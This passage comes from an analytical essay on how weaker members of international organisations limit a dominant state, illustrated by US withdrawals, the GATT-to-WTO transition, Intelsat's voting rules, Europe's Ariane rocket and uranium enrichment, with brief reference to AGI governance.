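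A withdrawal clause may provide less insurance than the model implies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no organisation that has refused to let a member leave, even where the treaty had no rule about withdrawal. A clause can therefore make leaving easier and more orderly, but states can leave without one. The model also assumes that a lawful exit does the departing state no harm, but the damage to credit ratings and later cooperation suggests otherwise. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in their book chapter *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that other governments and market analysts may treat withdrawal as backing out of a commitment, even when it is lawful.

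Exit clauses can still matter even if members rarely use them. In the model, no member ever uses its right to leave, because the core holds back just enough to keep every member in.

### When the dominant state is the one that leaves

Exit clauses protect dominant states too, and the United States has recently used them most conspicuously. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that it would withdraw from 66 international bodies, about half of them belonging to the United Nations. Most weren't formal organisations, and some, such as the United Nations University, had no member states. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only six formal organisations on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Leaving six would still be a sharp break with the past, since the United States had previously left 18 in all and never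 more than two in one year. It has also left the WHO, and its third departure from UNESCO is due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

These events challenge Stone's prediction that the United States would act with more restraint as it lost structural power. Besides leaving organisations, the United States has delayed or withheld its UN dues and blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appellate body. The prediction could still be right, because American alternatives in finance and defence may still be so much better than anyone else's that the conditions for restraint haven't arrived. Testing it requires a measure of structural power that doesn't depend on how the United States behaves.

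Using data on withdrawals, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states losing power are more likely to leave, while Stone expects a dominant state losing power to become more accommodating. Both could be true, but Stone's account leaves out the declining state's reason to bargain hard while it still has leverage. Decline can't be the whole explanation, because American policy has also moved away from that of most other governments on human rights, arms control and climate change, and diverging preferences also predict withdrawal.

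The choice of organisations fits Stone's theory better. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a veto on the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes and an outsized role in choosing the president. It is leaving smaller bodies in which it has less influence. We would expect this from the dominant state's own participation constraint, since an organisation it can't steer has to be worth joining for its ordinary work alone. But domestic politics would produce much the same list. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that Trump wants to show voters that the administration is acting against "woke" policies and government waste, and the United States can do that by leaving a timber organisation while giving up little.

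The withdrawals also show that how far a dominant state can override the rules depends on how much it values the organisation. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 to it and each override has a 28 percent chance of destroying that cooperation. The expected loss from each override is then 28, which in the earlier example was just enough to hold overrides to 30 percent of years, the most the weaker member would accept. If the dominant state comes to value the organisation half as much, the expected loss falls to 14, and it overrides the rules in 65 percent of years. The weaker member's threat to leave is as credible as before, but the dominant state now has less to lose, and the threat does little to deter a government that already plans to withdraw.

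The other members then have to decide whether to carry on alone. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) observes that some institutions decay after the United States withdraws while others prove resilient, and links resilience to alternative leaders and the institution's own authority. The remaining members of the WHO agreed a pandemic treaty after the United States announced in January 2025 that it was leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think such a broad and binding agreement might not have been possible with the United States involved, although they expect the loss of American money to reduce the WHO's knowledge and programmes. Weaker members that accept overrides to keep the dominant state in an organisation may therefore be giving up some agreements they could reach without it.

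## Does the limit hold when members have no alternative?

The other members of the WHO could carry on after the American withdrawal because the organisation still existed. But powerful states that leave an organisation can sometimes take most of its value with them and set up a replacement on their own terms. The remaining members then can't go back to what they had, and joining the replacement may be their least bad choice.

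In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber says states have "go-it-alone power" when they would gain from a new institution even if the others stayed out, so they don't need anyone's consent to create it. Other states may then join voluntarily, although they would have preferred that nothing had changed. If Gruber is right, the participation constraint protects weaker members much less than it seems to. They join because membership is better than their outside option, but the powerful states have made that outside option worse.

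Suppose an existing agreement is worth 6 a year to a weaker state. Two powerful states replace it with an institution that is worth 4 a year to the weaker state if it joins and leaves it with 1 if it stays out. It joins, because 4 is better than 1, but it is 2 a year worse off than under the old agreement. Whether the powerful states can do this depends on their alternatives. Say the old agreement is worth 10 to them and the new institution 15 if everybody joins. If the institution would still be worth 12 with only the willing members, they can go ahead even if the others refuse. If it would be worth only 8, their threat to go ahead is a bluff, and the weaker states can keep the old agreement by refusing together.

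The political scientist Terry Moe makes a more general version of the argument in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005). Theories of institutions borrowed from economics assume that people who dislike a deal can walk away, so whoever stays must be gaining. Moe responds with the example of a robber who demands your money or your life. An economist could call this a voluntary exchange, because the victim prefers losing a wallet to dying. It could also be called coercion, because the victim would rather have kept both and the robber has removed that choice. Moe thinks both descriptions are correct, because they compare the outcome with different starting points. An institution can likewise be a structure of cooperation for the states that designed it and a structure of power over everyone else.

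Gruber's own cases are the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the European Monetary System, which limited exchange-rate movements between European currencies. The United States and Canada signed a trade agreement in 1988, so Mexico faced Canadian competitors with better access to American customers. Mexico's government asked Washington for an agreement in 1990, but Gruber argues that it would have preferred no agreement at all, and that Italy and Britain felt the same about the monetary system that Germany and France had created. Moe considers the logic correct but expects some scholars to dispute the cases, because it is hard to work out what each government would have expected without the institution.

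### How the GATT became the WTO

The founding of the World Trade Organization in 1995 is a clearer example, because the powerful states openly removed the old arrangement, the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT's most-favoured-nation rule required each member to give all the others the best trade terms it gave any of them. This protected weaker members even when powerful ones made new rules without them.

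India used this protection after a round of negotiations that ended in 1979. An exemption in the GATT had let the United States put extra duties on subsidised imports without showing that the imports harmed American producers (Patterson and Patterson, 1994, *Road from GATT to MTO*). A new code on subsidies required proof of harm, but the United States refused to apply it to developing countries whose commitments it found unsatisfactory. It then put duties on Indian industrial fasteners without testing for harm. India complained that this broke the most-favoured-nation rule, and the United States eventually gave in (Lamp, *The club approach to multilateral trade lawmaking*).

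The next round, the Uruguay Round, began in 1986. The United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, wanted enforceable rules on services, investment and intellectual property such as patents. Many developing countries objected. *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* (Raghavan, 1990), a report from Geneva, says that some of their diplomats privately planned simply not to sign those agreements. They had good reason to think this would work, because an ordinary amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the GATT's roughly 100 members and bound only those that accepted it.

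By October 1990, however, the United States and the EC had circulated informal papers that proposed combining nearly all the agreements into a single package, which a country would have to accept or reject as a whole. The EC thought it unwise for the moment to leave the GATT and start again, but in its paper it kept the idea in reserve as "leverage" in case too few countries accepted the results.

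The treaty that created the WTO contained the disputed agreements and a new, legally separate version of the GATT. The United States and the EC joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligations to any country that stayed behind. A developing country that refused the patent rules would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. According to the WTO, all 125 members of the old GATT could join the WTO automatically once they accepted the Uruguay Round agreements and submitted commitments on goods and services. Almost all had done so within about two years.

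The withdrawal broke no rule, because the GATT allowed members to leave. Exit clauses are supposed to protect states that expect to be outvoted, but the strongest members used this one against states whose consent they couldn't otherwise get. By Kerr's count, only four governments had left the GATT before: the Republic of China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia. None of them was important enough to world trade for its exit to deprive the agreement of its value.

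The plan also needed both leading traders to leave the old agreement. If the EC had kept to it, a country outside the WTO would still have had guaranteed access to the European market. In the invented numbers above, staying out might then have been worth 5 instead of 1, and the weaker state would have refused to join. This supports the point drawn from Verdier's work that weaker members are safer when several strong states disagree with each other.

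The consensus rule gave weaker members little protection. In theory every GATT member could block a decision, but SUNS (1990), a news service covering trade talks, reported that the major traders first settled matters among themselves. The GATT's director-general then consulted a small group over working dinners, and the full membership saw the result at the end. *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (Steinberg, 2002) found that trade rounds began with bargaining by the rules and ended with bargaining by power, which can produce a consensus that leaves some members worse off. Steinberg argues that powerful states kept the consensus rule because it helped generate information they used to set the agenda.

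It is harder to show that developing countries lost by the change. The WTO package also gave them binding dispute settlement and phased out quotas on their textile exports. And the old GATT might not have kept protecting them. In 1988, for example, the United States imposed 100 percent tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil didn't grant patents on medicines. A government that expected more tariffs like these could reasonably prefer the WTO to what the GATT was becoming, even if it would have preferred the GATT of ten years earlier to both.

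### How far a poor outside option moves the limit

In the earlier example, a weaker member stays as long as 10 − 30*p* is at least *o*, where *p* is the share of years with an override and *o* is what the member would get outside. Removing the old status quo lowers *o*. If *o* falls from 1 to −5, perhaps because the member would lose its main export market, the member will stay even with overrides in half of all years, up from 30 percent. If *o* falls to −20, it will stay even with an override every year.

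| Outside option | Overrides the member will bear | What each override must cost the dominant state to keep within this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% of years | 28 |
| −5 | 50% of years | 20 |
| −20 | Every year | 0 |

At −20 the constraint still exists but no longer restrains anyone. If the outside option were even worse, the dominant state could also make each override more harmful without losing the member. Western European governments that relied on American rockets to launch their satellites were probably in the middle of this table, while a government that feared exclusion from AGI might have a worse outside option than any listed here.

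Poor alternatives can also allow an organisation to form where none otherwise would. When the weaker member's outside option was 1, no cost suited both sides, because the member needed more than the roughly 24.5 that the dominant state would accept. When the outside option is −5, the member settles for 20, so any cost between 20 and about 24.5 suits both. An observer would see everyone join and nobody leave, but the weaker member would get between −5 and −1.6 a year, when it could have had 1 outside before its alternatives got worse.

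### Members who can't leave can still hold back

A member with no alternative can still withhold effort by paying late, sending its less able staff, sharing less of what it knows and carrying out decisions slowly. Moe describes Margaret Levi's research on how rulers raise revenue, which found that even predatory rulers do so most efficiently when their subjects comply partly voluntarily. To get that compliance, a ruler may have to accept institutions that the public regards as somewhat legitimate.

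Suppose the dominant state can't lose any members, but each override leads them to hold back effort worth 10 to it. If its temptations still range from 0 to 40, it will override the rules in 75 percent of years. If they hold back effort worth 28 instead, overrides fall to 30 percent of years, the same as when the member had a tolerable outside option. Members without an exit can therefore be as well protected as members with one, provided the dominant state needs a lot from them that it can't take.

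There is fairly good evidence that members with no alternative withhold cooperation. Members of the Commonwealth of Independent States signed agreements to please Moscow and then ignored them. At the WTO, developing countries have withheld their consent. Lamp argues that the GATT worked as a club, in which the major traders chose whom to negotiate with and later compelled the rest to join on their terms. This method succeeded in founding the WTO, but was then very hard to repeat, because nearly every country was now a member and new rules needed the support, or at least the acquiescence, of them all.

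The Uruguay Round's farm rules allowed export subsidies only to countries that already used them, most of which were rich. At the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún, a new group of developing countries demanded changes. *Lawmaking in the Multilateral Trading System* (Lamp, 2013) recounts that the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, wrote down their demands and asked what they would offer in return. When nobody answered, he left. The conference collapsed a few days later, and WTO members have since agreed only on narrower matters, such as customs procedures.

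Being unable to leave may have made the developing countries more willing to organise, since they could improve their position only from inside. But they had more success blocking new rules than changing old ones, and refusing to agree restrains a dominant state only where that state can't get what it wants some other way. The United States could pursue its aims elsewhere. *Rewriting Trade History* (2025), a working paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, criticises the United States for turning to unilateral tariffs and coercive bilateral deals.

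The dominant state can also punish members that it catches holding back. Members should therefore be safest holding back on work where it can't tell whether they are unwilling or unable, such as expert advice or difficult research. This is a reasonable guess, but the trade cases provide no test of it, because governments block trade agreements openly.

### Would a leader tie its own hands?

A dominant state might restrain itself even if nobody could force it to. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, abandon them or build a lasting order. If it chooses a lasting order, it practises what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, giving up some of what it could take now in exchange for institutions that will keep favouring it. Weaker states accept the bargain because binding rules make both domination and abandonment less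 likely.

Ikenberry expects such bargains to be more attractive where power is more unequal, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. Members with poor outside options might therefore get more protection than Gruber's argument suggests. Stone expects more informality in the same conditions. Both could be right if the leader accepts rules but keeps exceptions for itself. Ikenberry acknowledges that after 1945 the United States tried to bind others while leaving itself as free as possible.

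Restraint makes sense only for a patient leader that expects its advantage to fade. Suppose domination would bring it 20 a year for ten years and nothing after that, while a rule-bound order would bring 12 a year for forty years. If the leader discounts future gains at 5 percent a year, the order is worth about 206 today and domination about 154. At 10 percent, domination is worth slightly more, about 123 compared with 117. If the leader thought it could dominate forever, it would prefer 20 a year to 12 at any discount rate.

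Ikenberry has historical evidence for strategic restraint, especially from the years after 1945. The United States was then at the height of its power, yet it led the creation of the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO. Relations among the rich democracies also stayed stable after the Soviet threat disappeared, which is hard to explain if that threat was all that held them together. But the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union when it built much of this order, so the period can't show how a leader would treat states it needed nothing from.

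Moe's discussion of seventeenth-century England gives another reason for doubt, because it suggests that a leader may refuse limits on its power even when it would benefit from them. The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast had argued that English kings gained when Parliament and independent courts limited their power, because lenders could then trust them to repay. Moe points out that the kings fiercely resisted these limits and that only violence and revolution settled the matter.

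### Resentment and later alternatives

A dominant state that exploits trapped members also risks losing them when a better alternative appears. A change of government in a member state may pose a related danger. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2005) asks whether this threat helps to explain why arrangements such as Europe's monetary union are so flexible. A government that joined reluctantly may lose office to one that wants to leave, so the institution's beneficiaries have reason to allow the losers some flexibility.

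There is evidence that states use alternatives once they have them, but much less evidence that they do so out of resentment. The founders of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank may have turned to it because it was faster, and Canada would have wanted new customers even without American coercion. A better test would compare members that a dominant state had treated well with members it had treated badly, after both gained the same alternative.

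The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that any new international order will come from middle powers, regional institutions or networks of officials, companies and campaigners. The dominant state can try to prevent this. Moe counts keeping attractive alternatives out of reach as a form of power, and the United States used this power in 1997 when it opposed an Asian Monetary Fund. Fear of later departures will restrain a dominant state only if it doubts that it can keep blocking alternatives.

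### Participation when refusal is ruinous

If legitimacy means voluntary participation, the WTO was highly legitimate as soon as nearly every trading country had joined, whatever led them to join. Some researchers also infer from participation that members benefit. Moe quotes a well-known project on institutional design, whose researchers assumed that states gain from taking part in institutions over the long haul "or else they will abandon them". Gruber's argument explains why participation doesn't show that members benefit.

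Participation is therefore good evidence of legitimacy only where a state could have borne the consequences of refusing. For other members, what they contribute beyond the minimum is more informative, such as whether they volunteer information and carry out decisions that nobody is checking. Following Moe's comparison of starting points, researchers can also ask whether a member would still choose the organisation if it could have the old arrangement back. They can't observe that choice, but they can look at what governments argued for while the old arrangement still existed. On that evidence, many developing countries accepted the WTO's patent rules without wanting them.

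## How did the limit work in earlier technology projects?

Members with no alternative today may be able to build one, though it can take a decade or more. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the United States had a near-monopoly outside the Soviet bloc on communications satellites, the rockets to launch them, and the export of enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. Its allies disliked this dependence, and some of them eventually ended it.

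### Why the United States shared its satellites

In February 1964, American diplomats were preparing to meet 22 European governments in Rome to discuss a worldwide satellite network. Their position paper, printed in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, said that only the United States had built and launched communications satellites, and that Europe would need many years to launch a competitive system. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company set up under a 1962 Act of Congress, was to build the network. It raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any treaty existed, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

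The United States therefore nearly had what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, but it had political reasons to want partners. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also appeal to developing countries. A network that Washington imposed on the world would have made poor propaganda. If the government had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a system mainly for rich countries, where most of the calls were.

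The project also needed foreign governments to cooperate, because a satellite link requires a ground station at each end. Those governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. This gave each government a little leverage, but only a large group could have spoiled the project by refusing.

The historian Hugh Slotten, in an article from the University of Otago, says European governments resisted because their undersea cables already gave them good links with their colonies. Forethought reports that they considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology wasn't good enough and decided to get the best terms they could. COMSAT wanted to talk to each government separately, but in March 1964 the Europeans replied that they were determined to negotiate together, and the US government accepted this.

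The Europeans also objected to a Pentagon proposal to use the same satellites for American military communications. They privately called it a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they couldn't join a system that was half reserved for the US military. The American armed forces ended up with separate satellites. European objections were one of several obstacles, since officials also doubted that one design could meet both needs. But the episode suggests that states unable to build a rival system could still refuse some terms, because they could go on using their cables.

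The American position paper said that US bargaining power might peak in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the technology. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT run the temporary one. The two sides struck roughly this bargain in August 1964, when eleven countries signed an interim treaty founding the organisation that became Intelsat. The United States got control at once, in return for a promise to renegotiate.

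### Who could block what

Each member's share of the investment determined its votes. The treaty text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (published by the UK Foreign Office, 1966), gives the United States 61 percent. (Forethought's figure of 60.1 percent is probably an error, because the United States would then have lost its majority once new members took all the votes the treaty allowed them.) Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each, and Western Europe as a whole had 30.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan held the remaining 8.5 percent. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on including them as a counterweight to the Europeans.

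An ordinary decision needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win alone as long as enough other members attended for a quorum. The treaty listed fourteen kinds of decision that were more important, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts, launches and charges. A proposal on any of these needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held, which meant 73.5 percent at the start. The other members had 39 percent between them, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States.

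The United States couldn't pass these decisions alone either. Even with Canada, Australia and Japan on its side, it needed another 4 points from Europe. The Europeans could therefore block a decision if they voted together, but Britain, France or West Germany could each let it pass by voting with the United States.

For some of the fourteen, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States could then overrule a united Europe if all three supported it. If any one of them sided with Europe, the proposal was blocked. Britain's 8.4 percent was just short of the 8.5 points the United States needed.

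This exception applied only to decisions needed to launch the first satellites and achieve basic global coverage, which the treaty scheduled for 1967. The United States cared most about these decisions. It wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, in high orbits, because they work with cheaper ground stations. AT&T had been developing satellites for lower orbits. Forethought argues that Washington accepted less influence later to control early choices like this one, and the wording of the exception supports this.

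The treaty also let new members take up to 17 percent of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion.

| | Share of votes in 1964 | Share once new members held 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| Western Europe | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| New members | 0% | 17.0% |

The United States would keep its majority, but Europe would lose its veto. Once new members held about 4.4 percent of the votes, the United States could get the extra 12.5 points without any European votes, provided all the other non-European members agreed. This would have taken some organising, because small members had to form groups with at least 1.5 percent of the votes to have a seat on the committee. But many of the new members were developing countries whose goodwill the United States was seeking, so the European veto was weaker than it looked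 in 1964.

Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This may mean that the members agreed, or that they didn't bother to oppose what they couldn't stop. Intelsat's spending suggests that they had something to complain about. As manager, COMSAT drew up the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose the contractors. Under the treaty, it had to accept the best bids and spread work among the members only when bids were comparable. This favoured American companies because they had started years earlier. By the early 1970s, the United States had supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat had spent 92 percent of its money there.

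Intelsat's rules already gave the United States control, so it didn't need to override them to get these results. In Stone's theory, a dominant state gives up formal control in ordinary times so that others will join. At Intelsat, the United States instead kept formal control and promised to give some of it up later.

### How the terms changed

The treaty required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements in 1969. The arrangements had to be open to any country in the International Telecommunication Union, protect the members' investments and give every member a chance to contribute to general policy. The treaty set a target date of 1 January 1970 for them, but kept the interim terms in force until they were replaced. Any member that preferred the interim terms could therefore gain by delaying.

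The talks took 27 months, according to Abbott Washburn, who led the US delegation for most of that time and chaired the conference. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), he says the breakthrough came in 1970, when Japan and Australia offered a package of compromises. The United States had brought both countries into Intelsat as a counterweight to Europe, but they were brokering a deal that reduced American control.

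The new treaty, which took effect in February 1973, barred any member from casting more than 40 percent of the votes. COMSAT gradually lost the management of the system. It stayed on under a six-year contract, after which Intelsat's own staff were to contract out as much work as practicable. SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, an entry in a directory of archives, describes the United States as still the dominant power in an organisation of more than 80 countries.

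The new treaty also required members that wanted their own satellite system to submit their plans to Intelsat. Intelsat would judge whether the system was technically compatible with its own and whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm. The United States had first opposed separate systems altogether, and then wanted Intelsat's judgments to be binding. The conference decided that they would only be recommendations, with no sanctions attached.

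The obligation to renegotiate explains why there was a conference in 1969, but not how much the United States conceded. The interim treaty promised members only a chance to contribute to policy, which the United States could have offered while keeping a majority of the votes.

Europe's existing capabilities don't explain the concessions either. When the conference agreed the text in May 1971, the Europeans had neither a communications satellite nor a rocket able to launch one. According to a history published by the European Space Agency (ESA), Intelsat had reached its third generation of satellites by 1969. Europe's joint space research organisation didn't approve its first communications satellite programme until December 1971.

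But the United States may have been responding to what it expected Europe to do. Forethought writes that in 1964 all parties expected the American lead to shrink. In 1966 the head of NASA warned that Europe could put a working communications satellite into orbit once it finished its launch site in French Guiana. An official on the president's space council predicted the same year that regional systems were coming, and that Intelsat would break up if it didn't make room for them.

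The Europeans also resented American control. A 1966 NASA paper said Intelsat's health depended partly on its main members feeling like partners rather than puppets, and Washburn remembered France as the most difficult delegation. But the Europeans had disliked American control from the beginning and accepted it anyway, so resentment alone can't explain why they got better terms in 1971 than in 1964.

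Washburn's own explanation is that COMSAT's managers could see the organisation outgrowing American control. Membership rose from 69 countries to 79 during the talks, and more countries were building ground stations. Washburn had reason to favour COMSAT, since he had negotiated partly on its behalf and bought some of its shares for his daughter, but the membership figures support his explanation. By then, the United States needed many governments to keep using the network, and had already got most of what it wanted. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

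Most likely, the treaty obligation set the date, while the growing membership and the prospect of European competition determined most of the terms. The United States kept its majority for eight and a half years, and COMSAT ran the system for almost fifteen.

The freedom to build separate systems later proved useful to the United States too. When Washburn gave his interview in 1985, American regulators had just approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. He pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat, which by then had 110 members, found that the new systems would harm it.

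### Symphonie and Ariane

The preamble to the 1964 treaty expressed the members' wish for a single global satellite system, but no article forbade them to build another. To make up for this, President Johnson approved a directive in September 1965 that denied other countries American help with communications satellites, including launches, unless they promised in writing to follow Intelsat's rules. Western European governments had no suitable rocket, so the directive in effect gave the United States a veto that the treaty didn't. That veto fits the definition of an override, although the United States exercised it outside the organisation.

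France and West Germany soon ran into this policy. Their communications satellite, Symphonie, grew out of a cooperation agreement they signed in 1963, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. The CIA concluded in *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* that their motives were mixed, but that a primary one was to improve Europe's position in aerospace technology relative to the United States.

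In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA to launch two satellites. NASA replied in October that it would do so for a fee, if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental and if any later use complied with Intelsat's rules. The directors took this to mean that the United States would refuse to launch a European satellite meant for regular service, and they backed a European rocket.

American officials loosened the 1965 directive in 1967, partly because they feared that strict controls would push Europe into building a competing system. According to a memorandum in the US National Archives, if the United States agreed to launch a domestic satellite for Canada outside Intelsat, it could not deny Europe the same help, because the Europeans would complain of discrimination.

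In October 1970 the State Department told European governments that it would launch their satellites unless Intelsat found against them. The Europeans took this to mean that only a two-thirds vote against a satellite could block its launch, so the support of 26 of the 77 members would be enough. Four months later, after pressure from COMSAT and American aerospace companies, the department wrote that a satellite needed a two-thirds vote in its favour, or 52 supporters. An official argued in a letter published by the department that it was up to the Intelsat negotiators to clear up the ambiguity in the draft treaty.

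The negotiators made Intelsat's verdicts advisory, but in September 1971 the United States announced that it would treat them as binding when deciding whether to launch a satellite. The United States had failed to get sanctions into the treaty, but it could achieve much the same effect by refusing to launch satellites.

The two Symphonie satellites eventually flew on American rockets. Europa II, the European rocket that was supposed to carry them, failed on a test flight in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union couldn't offer a launch before 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American conditions, and the satellites went up in December 1974 and August 1975. Airbus, which absorbed some of the companies that built them, writes that these conditions, which it calls a "catch", drove European decisions on space for years.

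European ministers had already approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973. Many of the reasons for building it predated the dispute over Symphonie. Several European countries had been planning a joint rocket since 1960, at first to make use of a British missile. France wanted independence from the United States in rockets, as it did in nuclear weapons. Relations with Washington were also poor for other reasons. Venditti (2019), in *Europeanization of Space*, connects Europe's greater boldness in the 1970s with economic crisis, the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, which had weakened confidence in American leadership.

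But these older motives had produced no working rocket, partly because the governments wanted different things. Britain thought buying American launches would be cheaper. West Germany had stopped supporting a European rocket after Europa II failed, and only France and Belgium had backed the idea throughout. The 1973 agreement succeeded because it gave each of the three largest countries its own project. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, France got Ariane, Britain got a maritime communications satellite, and Germany got a leading role in Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly on the American space shuttle.

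André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that the governments would never have agreed to build Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. He wasn't neutral, but he may well be right, since the outcome of the negotiations was uncertain until the last moment. France already wanted a rocket, and the American conditions gave it a strong argument to use on partners who would otherwise have preferred to buy launches.

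Ariane first flew in December 1979, more than eleven years after NASA's reply about Symphonie and six and a half years after the decision to build the rocket. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed* called Ariane the space shuttle's top competitor, in a report on a failed launch that destroyed an Intelsat satellite. By then Intelsat was buying launches from Europe, and the United States could no longer decide which communications satellites Europeans put into orbit.

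### Enriched uranium

Only 0.7 percent of the atoms in natural uranium are the isotope uranium-235, and most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to 2 to 3 percent. In 1975 the GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, reported that the United States was the only country enriching uranium for others on a large scale. French and British plants could only meet those countries' own needs. The Soviet Union had begun to offer enrichment to Western Europe and Japan at slightly lower prices and on more flexible terms.

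These sales didn't go through an international organisation. Each customer's government had an agreement with the United States that promised "equitable access" to American plants. American officials had told Congress and foreign governments that this meant first come, first served, for American and foreign customers alike.

In May 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, made its terms much stricter. Customers had been able to sign a contract about a year before their first delivery, but now they had to sign eight years ahead and commit to at least ten years of supply. The Commission's capacity was running out, so it wanted to know how much demand to plan for. It set a deadline of 30 June 1974 for customers who would need their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982.

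Demand exceeded the plants' capacity. The Commission stopped signing contracts on 9 June 1974 but made an exception for four reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised those countries fuel. Another 93 requests had to wait. This is a clear case of a dominant state setting aside its usual procedure for a political purpose.

If the Commission had then kept to first come, first served, Japan would have received firm contracts for 25 of its 27 requests, and Western Europe for only one of its 33. Officials thought this unfair and moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico. Forty-five foreign requests received only conditional contracts, which would take effect if American regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers in any case,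 but no American company had firmly committed to building the extra plant this might require.

The Commission then stopped offering long-term contracts. An official quoted in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) transcript recalled that the government "closed the order book" in the summer of 1974, with 323,000 megawatts of generating capacity under contract.

European governments were already working on alternatives. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had signed a treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco, and France was leading a second group, Eurodif. In March 1974 the Commission's office in Brussels reported that Europeans had little interest in American contracts, partly because the plans for Eurodif and Urenco were becoming firmer and power companies wanted to be free to buy from them.

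Three months later, the same power companies rushed to sign up. At the end of May the Brussels office expected requests for seven reactors, but by the deadline it had received requests for 33. The GAO couldn't fully explain the change. It suggested that Urenco had fallen behind schedule, and that France had expanded its nuclear programme after the oil crisis by more than its share of Eurodif's output could supply. The Europeans apparently wanted American contracts in case their own enrichment plants were late. When the United States stopped taking orders, it made them more dependent on those plants.

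This probably encouraged the European projects, but it didn't start them. In July 1974, before the United States had announced that it was ending long-term contracts, a British minister told Parliament about a resolution by the European Community's governments on building enrichment capacity (Hansard, 1974). The GAO said only that the American decision may have further encouraged foreign suppliers. The oil crisis was probably more important. Signed and pending contracts came to 364,000 megawatts, but the American plants could support at most about 320,000, so even a supplier that treated everyone fairly would have had to turn some customers away.

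The American government didn't want to lose its position as the leading supplier. The GAO warned that the United States would lose influence over the spread of nuclear weapons if its customers found other suppliers. A paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library discusses how the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, could show other governments that the United States was committed to keeping that position. But the government wanted private companies to build the next plants, and the companies hadn't committed to doing so. The United States weakened its own monopoly at least partly because Americans disagreed about who should pay for expansion.

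Eurodif began production in 1979, about six years after the new American terms and nine years after the Urenco treaty. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States had an effective monopoly in the 1970s, which ended when Europe developed its own capacity in the 1980s. By 1990, according to another article in the same magazine, most of the world's power companies could buy from four main producers. In less than twenty years, the United States went from supplying nearly all the enriched uranium traded outside the Soviet bloc to being one of four large suppliers.

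### Slow reactions by a few capable members

The American conditions on Symphonie led the United States to lose its control over European launches, but only after more than eleven years. NASA set those conditions under Johnson, and Nixon and Ford had both left office by the time Ariane first flew under Carter. An impatient government gives little weight to a loss that far off. Suppose an override gains the dominant state 10 units of benefit now but will lose it 20 when the other members finish a substitute. If the substitute takes eleven years and the state discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the loss is equivalent to about 11.7 today, which outweighs the gain. At 10 percent, it is equivalent to only 7, so the state still benefits from the override. If the substitute took just two years, the loss would be equivalent to more than 16 even at 10 percent, and would again outweigh the gain.

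The dominant state may show restraint earlier if its officials expect a substitute to emerge. American officials loosened their launch policy in 1967 and made concessions at Intelsat in 1971 partly because they expected Europe to become a competitor. But this restraint was fragile. COMSAT and the aerospace companies wanted to protect their immediate business, and they got the launch policy tightened again even though NASA officials had warned for years about the possible consequences.

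Only some members could impose the penalty. France, West Germany and Britain had the engineers and money to build rockets and enrichment plants, but even they had to work together. France needed partners to share the cost of Ariane and provide customers for it, and could get them only by supporting their projects in return. Japan lost six firm uranium contracts in the American reallocation of 1974, more than any other country, but had no enrichment industry to turn to. Smaller countries depended even more on what others built, though they could buy from the new suppliers once these existed.

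The Europeans already had reasons to build each substitute, so American conduct mostly affected how urgent the work seemed and who was willing to pay for it. A dominant state therefore probably runs the greatest risk of losing its monopoly when some members already want independence and need only a good argument to persuade the rest.

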